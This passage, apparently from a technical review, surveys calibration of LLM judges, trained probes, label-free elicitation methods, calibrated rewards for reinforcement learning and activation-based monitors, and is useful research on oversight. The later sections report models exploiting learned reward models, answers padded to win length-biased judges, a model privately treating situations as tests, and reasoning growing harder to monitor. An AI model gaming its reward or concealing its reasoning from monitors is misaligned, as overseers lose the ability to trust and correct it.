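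Stated probabilities also better separated the pairs A won from those it lost, at least at the extremes. A's win rate was 64 percentage points higher in the highest range than in the lowest, compared with 30 points for label probabilities. A temperature adjustment could bring the 98% closer to 61%, but it couldn't widen that 30-point gap. Both measures were erratic in the middle ranges, some of which may contain few pairs. Landesberg suggests that asking for only a letter makes the model commit to an answer, while asking for a probability makes it consider its uncertainty.

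Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench. They measured confidence in three ways: a stated score from 0 to 100, the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority, and, for eight of the models, the label probabilities. GPT-4o was right on about half the pairs, and its calibration error was 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.47 for repeated sampling and 0.45 for label probabilities. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was right on 77% to 85% of pairs, depending on the method, and its errors were 0.12, 0.07 and 0.07, in the same order. Stated confidence was better calibrated than label probabilities for six of the eight models with both measures.

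The figures for the weakest models should be read with some caution. Mistral-Nemo was right on only about 20% of pairs, far below the 50% it would get by guessing, so the scoring may have counted other problems, such as unreadable replies, as wrong choices. Because confidence in the favoured label can't fall below 0.5, accuracy this low guarantees a large calibration error.

The prompt asked for the confidence score before the explanation, so writing out their reasoning can't explain the advantage of stated confidence in models that don't reason first. Models may instead habitually say "90" where their label probability would be 99. GPT-4.1 gave a score within 5 points of either end of the scale on only 1% of pairs, but within 15 points on 74%. A habit of stating moderate numbers would reduce calibration error even if the scores didn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

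GPT-4.1's stated scores still gave some indication of when its verdicts were right. Its verdicts were right 83% of the time when the score was within 10 points of either end of the scale, which covered 38% of pairs, but only about 54% of the time when the score was between 10 and 15 points from an end. An overseer who accepted every verdict within 15 points of an end would get 69% right, whereas at least 85% would be right if the scores were accurate probabilities.

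Repeated sampling often fails because a judge can make the same mistake ten times. Combining different judges does better. When Tian and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B the verdicts and explanations of several models and asked it to decide, its accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and its calibration error fell from 0.12 to 0.06. A weighted vote, without a model to combine the explanations, reached 82% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.08. But GPT-4o gained no accuracy when it did Qwen's job, and became slightly more overconfident.

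### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer because it appears to have written it. They showed a model a question and one of the possible answers, placing the answer either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Across six open-weight models, confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's own turn. The difference was 16 percentage points when they measured the probability the model gave to "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

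The researchers did this with all four options of each question, so the "own" answers included options the model would not have chosen. The effect therefore comes from who appears to be speaking. Chae and colleagues found a similar effect with the label "your own selection". Since only one option could be right, the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's.

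The proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it. This lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the type of question. It also lowered the error for GPT-5.2, by 0.08 to 0.11, and on tests of arithmetic and common misconceptions. All of these tests used questions with objective answers.

Lowering every confidence by the same amount would also reduce an overconfident model's calibration error, but it wouldn't help anyone find the model's mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear separation overall between confidence in correct and incorrect answers. But one group of wrong answers received confidence close to 0 when placed in the user's message and up to 60% when placed in the model's own turn. Moving the answer to the user's message would therefore help an overseer notice errors in at least that group.

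A judge usually reads both answers in the user's message, but it gives its verdict in its own turn. If an overseer then asks how sure it is of that verdict, the same bias could raise the confidence it reports. A simple precaution would be to start a new conversation and present the verdict as someone else's, though this study didn't test that on pairwise verdicts.

### A probe trained to be calibrated

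Label probabilities are of little use after written reasoning, so in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict whether the judge's verdict is right. Unlike the probes that predict which answer people prefer, this one only estimates the verdict's reliability and does not change the verdict.

The judge reads a pair of answers, reasons in writing, mentions any doubts and gives its verdict. The probe then computes a weighted sum of the activations at the last token in a middle layer, limited to the range 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights that minimise the Brier score over 4,000 pairs with known labels, half of them human preferences and half questions with right and wrong answers. The Brier score suits this purpose because it penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

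The table gives the calibration error for two of the eight judges. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the probe's training data, while the probe was not trained on any data from JudgeBench or RewardBench. Sampled confidence is the share of ten verdicts that favour an answer.

| Judge | Test | Stated | Sampled | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Held-out objective questions | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
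| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | Held-out objective questions | 0.108 | 0.145 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

On difficult pairs, the probe was much better calibrated than majority voting over ten samples, and it needed one run of the judge instead of ten. On human preferences, majority voting was slightly better for the Qwen judge.

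On the easier RewardBench pairs, the probe did worse because it was underconfident. The judges are right on about nine in ten of those pairs, so their confidence, which is usually too high, is about right there. The probe was trained on harder pairs and probably kept the lower confidence it learned from them. It also gave high confidence to fewer verdicts than the judges did when stating their own confidence, but a larger share of those verdicts were right. An overseer who accepts only the probe's high-confidence verdicts would therefore make fewer mistakes but send more cases to people. Radharapu and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade in fields such as medicine and law.

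The probe improved calibration far more than discrimination. On JudgeBench, the AUROC for Llama 70B was 0.58 for both the probe and stated confidence, and for Qwen 32B it was 0.71 for the probe and 0.69 for stated confidence. For one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence did better. Most of the improvement therefore came from setting confidence at the right general level, as Judge 1 does, and only a little from recognising which verdicts were wrong. The highest token probability was even less useful, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.51 for the ordinary Llama and Qwen judges.

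### Abstention when the habit is strong

A judge can abstain when its confidence is low, and the overseer then sends the case elsewhere. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared two signals for deciding when to abstain, the margin of the judge's own verdict and the confidence of a probe that predicts the preferred answer. They ranked cases by each signal and combined the results for every cutoff into one score. Judging by their other figures, this score seems to be the accuracy of the accepted cases, averaged over all cutoffs.

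| Benchmark | Verdict margin | Probe confidence | Judges for which the probe did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial LLMBar | 0.431 | 0.822 | 100% |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.744 | 0.921 | 98% |
| MT-Bench | 0.780 | 0.823 | 48% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.667 | 0.671 | 32% |
| JudgeBench | 0.567 | 0.555 | 30% |
| hh-rlhf | 0.622 | 0.592 | 22% |

On adversarial LLMBar, the verdict margin scored 0.431, lower than the judges' overall accuracy of 0.456 with order averaging and 0.483 without. Accepting only the verdicts with the widest margins therefore gave worse results than accepting all of them.

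A strong habit can produce this pattern, because the judge becomes more confident in a wrong answer as the habit favors that answer more strongly. In the first section's example, the judge's preference for length (−1.1) outweighed its information about quality (0.6), and it picked the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.62. If the difference in length doubles, the preference subtracts 2.2 and the confidence in the wrong answer rises to 0.83.

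The difference between 0.431 and 0.822 overstates how much better the probe is at spotting doubtful cases. The lens probe was right on 75.8% of these pairs before any abstention, so selecting cases by confidence added only about 6 points. The rest comes from the probe's better verdicts, which it learned from labels on the same kind of pairs. On JudgeBench and hh-rlhf, the judge's own margin was slightly more useful.

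Mukherjee and Sitaram also tried a rule that accepts verdicts only where accuracy is at least 90%. It accepted the verdicts on every pair in RewardBench 2 and 88% of the easier RewardBench pairs, but on none of the pairs in the difficult, subjective benchmarks. A rule like this saves little work on the tasks where people most want help.

### What calibration shows about knowledge and habit

A judge can be well calibrated without recognising quality. Suppose people choose the longer answer 85% of the time when the difference in length is large and 65% of the time when it is small. A judge that only counts words could give the longer answer a probability of 0.85 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. It would be perfectly calibrated against human labels, and its more confident verdicts would match those labels more often.

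Even with objective labels in place of human ones, a judge can be calibrated without knowing which answer is better. If longer proofs are correct in 80% of pairs, a judge that always gives the longer proof a probability of 0.80 is calibrated, even if it never checks any steps. On new pairs where the longer proof is correct only 20% of the time, it would still give 0.80 and pick the wrong proof in four pairs out of five. A judge that checks the steps would stay calibrated if the new proofs were no harder to check. Calibration is therefore better evidence of knowledge when it holds after a change in how length, style and familiarity relate to quality.

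Poor calibration doesn't show that a judge lacks knowledge either. If post-training multiplies all of a judge's log-odds by four, a well-calibrated probability of 0.70 becomes 0.97, but the order of its verdicts from least to most confident stays the same. Temperature adjustment worked in the study by Kadavath and colleagues, which suggests that something like this had happened to their RLHF models. GPT-5's stated probabilities also contained information that its label probabilities for the same pairs mostly lacked, although the different question may have led the model to work out something new.

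Poor discrimination between right and wrong verdicts is harder to explain as distortion at the output, because adjusting the temperature can't fix it. For Llama 70B on JudgeBench, stated confidence, sampling and a trained probe all had an AUROC near 0.58, so the judge probably had little information about which of its verdicts were wrong. It could still have had information that none of these methods detects.

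### When to send a case to a person

Whether a referral is worthwhile depends on how often the judge and the person are right on that kind of case, and on what mistakes and reviews cost:

refer the case if (person's accuracy − judge's accuracy at this confidence) × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

Suppose a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, and the human reviewer is right 95% of the time. The overseer should then refer every case in which the judge's accuracy is below 85%. If the question is so hard that the reviewer is right only 65% of the time, the cutoff falls to 55%, and few referrals would be worthwhile.

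The accuracy in this rule must be the accuracy measured at a given level of confidence, not the confidence itself. An overseer can measure it on labelled cases from the same task, even if the judge is badly calibrated. This takes a fair number of labels, because even if 95 of 100 accepted verdicts are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The overseer also has to measure it again when the task changes, as the probe's underconfidence on RewardBench shows.

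Using a confidence signal to decide which cases to refer should also work better than referring cases at random. Landesberg tested this on 500 prompts by replacing GPT-5's choice among four answers with the best one on a quarter of the prompts. Average quality was 0.798 when those prompts were selected at random and 0.836 when they were selected perfectly. Selecting the prompts with the smallest gap between the two highest scores gave only 0.800, largely because the top scores were nearly always tied. When GPT-5 also stated a 95% interval around each score, selecting the prompts with the widest intervals gave 0.808, about a quarter of the possible improvement over random selection.

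Those intervals were poorly calibrated, since they contained the reference score only 74% of the time, but they were still useful for referral. Their width was almost unrelated to whether the choice was wrong (a correlation of 0.08). Among the wrong choices, though, wider intervals were moderately associated with larger losses of quality (0.34).

An overseer who sends only low-confidence cases to a person for review will miss the confident mistakes that a strong habit produces. The person should therefore also review a random sample of the high-confidence verdicts. The sample should include enough verdicts in which the judge chose the longer or more polished answer to estimate the error rate on them. If that rate is higher than the judge's past accuracy at that confidence predicts, the overseer should stop accepting such verdicts automatically until someone measures the judge's accuracy again.

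## Training and labelling experiments that rely on these signals

Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if the person can judge them. When answers are too hard for people to check, a developer may have to train on a model's own judgments without knowing how many are wrong. Training also changes the answers the judge sees, so a signal that works on current answers may fail on the ones the model learns to write.

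### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label whole datasets without any human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, doesn't judge each example separately. It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For pairs of answers, each example is a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and its label is true or false. The method gives each set of labels a score:

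score = α × Σ ln P(label | its example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The probabilities are those the model assigns to the answers "True" and "False", and α is a weight that starts at 50. Two labels contradict each other if they can't both be correct, for example if one ranks A above B and the other ranks B above A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each. Suppose the labels match the ordinary idea of harmlessness, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.90 given the other three. The score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.90, or −21. If the labels instead mark as true the claims that favour honesty and hacking the tests, no single idea explains them. The probabilities might then fall to 0.30, and the score to −241.

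Labelling all four claims true would also make the labels easy to predict. With a probability of 0.95 for each label, the first term is −10, and the two contradictions, each counted twice, subtract only 4. This useless labelling would get the highest score, −14, so the search has to repair contradictions directly instead of relying on the penalty.

The search starts from eight randomly labelled examples. Each step picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current labels, and resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination of labels with the highest score. The search keeps any change that raises the total score, and keeps a change that lowers it by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks during the search. Labelling takes two to four steps per example on average. Later steps can revisit earlier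 labels, so accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained model on its own labels. They used Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the other tasks. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of models trained on other labels.

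| Task | Correct labels | Labels from human annotators | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

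When Wen and colleagues simply asked the pretrained models, accuracy was 48% on the mathematics task, 60% on misconceptions and 50% on helpfulness. The later gains came without outside information about which answers were right, so the models must already have held information that they hardly used when prompted.

The results on the blog posts are the best evidence that this information can go beyond what people would say. Human annotators identified the male author only 60% of the time, so a model that predicted their choices could not have reached 80%. The results on the misconceptions are also evidence that the model doesn't merely repeat popular opinion. But many texts correct well-known misconceptions, so a model that predicts what an informed person would say could also do well on them.

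The lead over human labels on helpfulness is weaker evidence. Each human training label came from one annotator, while the test labels were the majority view of four. A method that avoids individual annotators' random errors could outperform the human labels by learning only the preferences annotators share, including any for longer answers. Neither part of the score excludes the rule that the longer response is always better, because that rule contains no contradictions and a model can easily predict its labels from one another.

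Wen and colleagues also compared their coherent labels with correct labels to which they had added random errors, keeping overall accuracy the same. The models did better with the coherent labels. The errors in those labels probably match what the model already treats as correct, so they interfere less with what it has learned. The advantage carries a risk for an overseer, because further training can average out random errors but will reinforce systematic ones.

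### The poem test

Wen and colleagues built a task to show where the method fails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and the researchers defined that poem as the better one. They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better. Its coherent labels matched the hidden rule no more often than guessing would.

A set of poems can be labelled coherently in many ways, for instance by rhyme, mood or general polish. The search favours the most salient concept, meaning the one the model can most easily recognise and apply across the examples. Nothing in the task indicated that the rule concerned the sun, so no method could have found it without labels.

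If a developer wants blunt answers and the model associates good answers with tact, the search will produce coherent labels that favour tact. The developer can't detect this mismatch from the score, because it measures how well the labels fit together, not whether they follow the intended concept. Wen and colleagues therefore say that people would still need to write the principles and check how the model interprets them.

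### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model, using the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model based on Anthropic's production human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained with Claude's labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

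A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus assigned those scores. If it shares a habit with the pretrained Sonnet model, the comparison would count that habit as quality.

Testing the reward models directly on RewardBench gave a less favourable result. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the label-free reward model averaged 79%, below the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, the human-supervised model reached 66%, while most of the others were close to guessing. Claude 4 Sonnet therefore still learned something about difficult comparisons from human labels that it did not learn from its own coherent labels. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the label-free reward model was slightly better than the human-supervised one. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), an earlier summary of the work, also reported that a label-free assistant based on Haiku 3.5 beat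 its human-supervised counterpart.

### Three conditions that ordinary benchmarks leave out

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) compares Internal Coherence Maximization with simpler label-free methods, and warns that these may fail where people consistently hold a salient but wrong belief. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests for such methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual datasets are too easy because truth is the most salient feature, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has an answer.

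The experiments tested prompts and probes on pretrained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One kind of prompt asked the question directly. Another, called bootstrapping, included examples that the model had labelled itself, and these labels were updated over several rounds. Bootstrapping is similar to Internal Coherence Maximization but needs less compute, and earlier work found its labels about as accurate.

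Some of the probes, including the principal-component probe and contrast-consistent search, used no labels. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction along which "yes" and "no" endings to the same question get confident and opposite scores. Another probe learned from labels on a very easy task, recognising true statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers then applied it unchanged to the difficult task.

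#### Salient features unrelated to truth

For each mathematics problem, the models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. A professor's opinion is some evidence, but adding this remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed most by less than 2.

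Changing the prompt did little to make the methods track the feature it asked about. On a set of political statements, every method tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt asked about leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except some ensembles of probes still tracked leaning more closely. On online comments, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness or more closely, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

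These results are some evidence against Young's hypothesis, which assumes that the question's wording activates the right direction. But the failure on political statements may partly reflect missing knowledge, since a model with 8 billion parameters won't have learned whether many of them are accurate.

#### Unbalanced training sets

Most real activity is harmless, so a detector of malicious behaviour may have few or no examples of it to learn from. This especially affects probes that subtract average activations. If every claim in the training set is correct, the "yes" ending is always true and the "no" ending is always false. Subtracting the average for each ending then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words.

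On mathematics, the label-free probes got clearly worse when every training solution was correct, as predicted. By the same reasoning, they should also have failed when every solution was incorrect, but they did as well as with balanced data or better.

Canavan and colleagues also used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe fitted to number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, and it did so only on the larger model, scoring 0.87 there and 0.67 on the smaller one. The other methods failed even though the data contained an accidental clue, because 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones included a command written by a weaker model.

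#### Questions without an answer

For the last test, the researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method would give the mathematical solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in between. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all scores

with both kinds of question counting equally. If the political scores are as spread out as the mathematics scores and have the same average, the result is 50%. If their variance is only a tenth as large, it rises to 91%.

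Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the prompts or probes without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%, meaning they were about as confident in the political claims as in the mathematics. An overseer who accepted only confident verdicts would accept many on questions that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing the two datasets is artificial and that some methods mainly learned to tell them apart.

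#### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

Canavan and colleagues hoped that a group of probes would contain at least one that tracked truth. They combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the group or by its accuracy on the number comparisons. They also trained a single probe on both the label-free objective and the labelled easy task.

These methods helped in some cases. For example, ensembles of principal-component probes were the only method that did not favour political leaning over accuracy. But none worked reliably across the three challenges, and one ensemble weighted by the easy task became worse at separating right from wrong mathematics in the mixed test.

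If anything, the results overstate how well label-free probes work, because the researchers used the correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". But they didn't test fine-tuning or the full search by Wen and colleagues, which might work better. A developer without labels would have no direct way to notice any of these failures.

### Training on verdicts, probes and human labels

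A probe that uses labels for the task avoids some of these problems, and Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether its judgments make better training data than the judge's verdicts. They labelled the same pairs of answers in three ways, using a judge's verdicts, their lens probe and human labels. They then trained small models on each set of labels by direct preference optimization and measured the models' accuracy on held-out pairs with human labels.

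| Pairs | Judge | Size of trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial LLMBar | Qwen 7B | 1.5 billion | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| Adversarial LLMBar | Qwen 7B | 3 billion | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen 7B | 1.5 billion | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 9B | 1.5 billion | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen 7B | 3 billion | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

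On LLMBar, only 53% of the verdict labels were right, so the models trained on them had little to learn from. Probe labels closed about 90% of the gap between verdict and human labels for the smaller model. The test had only 80 pairs, so the 78.7% result has a margin of error of about 9 points, but the advantage over verdict labels is too large to be due to chance.

The result doesn't show that the model trained on the probe's labels learned to judge quality. The shorter answer is better in about 80% of these pairs, so a model that learned only to prefer short answers would score about as well. Repeating the experiment with pairs balanced for length would help settle this.

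Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute the small gains on RewardBench 2 to weaker confounding. But by their own measure, length predicts the labels even better there (96%) than on LLMBar (80%). A simpler explanation is that verdict labels already worked well, leaving little room for improvement. The average judge was right on only 68.4% of these pairs, so if the Qwen and Gemma judges were typical, the trained models became much more accurate than their labels. They may have learned a simple rule despite the many wrong labels, and length is an obvious candidate. In a repeat of the last comparison in the table, the probe's small advantage disappeared.

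The probe needs human labels, so the labels it produces are most useful when human labels are scarce and unlabelled pairs are plentiful. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels outperformed verdict labels by 1.1 points with 1,387 pairs and by 2.9 points with 256 or 512.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tried to improve a Mistral judge by fine-tuning all 23.6 billion of its parameters on 3,349 human labels. They fitted a probe with 41 parameters to the same labels. On 590 held-out pairs, the original judge was right 70.0% of the time, the fine-tuned judge 65.9% and the probe 75.3%. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on safety comparisons from 71.6% to 56.9% and raised it on the other questions combined from 69.0% to 71.5%. They used a standard fine-tuning recipe without adjusting its settings, so better fine-tuning might well avoid the loss.

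### A calibrated judge as a reward

Reinforcement learning tests a signal more severely than training on a fixed set of labels, because the model keeps writing new answers and the judge keeps scoring them. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran such an experiment on mathematics problems, where they could compare every score with an answer key.

The judge was a typed decision model, which computes its probabilities with a trained readout. Their own company, FuturixAI, built it from Qwen3.8-27B. They asked it whether a solution's final answer was correct, averaged its probabilities over both orders of the two options, and adjusted the result with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions from other models. For comparison, they used the ordinary answer probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B with the same prompt, averaging and adjustment.

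They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, for 100 steps with each reward, keeping everything else the same.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training | Calibration error on the model's answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary answer probabilities | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Trained readout | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

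The trained readout roughly halved the calibration error and matched the answer key without access to it. It is unclear whether the readout is a better reward than ordinary answer probabilities, because its lead was 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run.

The training method helps explain why better calibration made so little difference. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If a judge scores all eight answers 0.1 too low, the training signal doesn't change. Ranking within the group matters more, and the two judges ranked answers about equally well, with an overall AUROC of 0.956 for the readout and 0.943 for answer probabilities. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so there were no right answers to rank above wrong ones.

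The readout's better calibration depended partly on the decision model's further training. On a separate set of answers, Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a new readout to the activations of the unmodified Qwen model, which lowered the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.198. A new readout on the decision model's activations lowered it to 0.177. About half of the improvement was therefore available in the original activations.

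The reward did worse on difficult problems. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed, using the readout's probability plus partial credit for correct early steps as the reward. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The adjustment had come from problems of mixed difficulty and didn't carry over to this set, where most answers were wrong. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the answer key was used as the reward, a difference that could be due to chance.

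Judging whether a final answer is correct is a much narrower task than judging whether a response is good. A conventional reward model beat the readout on two of three benchmarks of preferences between responses. The judge was also about sixteen times the size of the model it trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a model as capable as the judge.

### What optimisation does to a signal

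Suppose a judge adds 0.6 to an answer's log-odds for a sound argument and 0.3 for every extra hundred words. A model that can't produce a sound argument can gain more by adding 300 words, which raises the log-odds by 0.9. Length may have been a useful sign of quality before training, because capable writers explained more, but it no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones once training has made every answer long. A test on answers collected before training would miss this failure.

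A model trained against a probe can also find wording that raises the probe's score without improving the answer, even if the probe reads a separate, frozen judge. If the probe reads the model being trained, training can also change that model's activations, so the probe's direction may no longer represent what it did when researchers fitted it.

A judge's mistakes matter more when training optimizes harder against its judgments. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of labels can teach a model those mistakes but, unlike reinforcement learning, doesn't search for new answers that exploit them. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 avoided learned reward models for reasoning partly because models had learned to exploit them.

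In their own main run, Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign of exploitation. The readout's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout. Answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, but they grew almost as much when the reward came from the answer key, so the judge's habits probably weren't the cause. This is encouraging, but training a small model for 100 steps is a mild test.

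The check also required an answer key. Where nobody can verify the answers, a developer could mix in problems with known answers and watch for a growing gap between reward and accuracy. This would catch exploitation only if the exploitation also occurred on those problems.

### Activation-based monitors in practice

Another reason for developers to read activations is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

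Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. Training for accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

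Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less useful as evidence, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. These monitors look for misbehaviour rather than choosing the better of two answers, so their use isn't evidence that activations reliably measure quality. A monitor that only observes a model doesn't influence its training, but if developers retrain the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, they may select for behaviour that the monitor misses.
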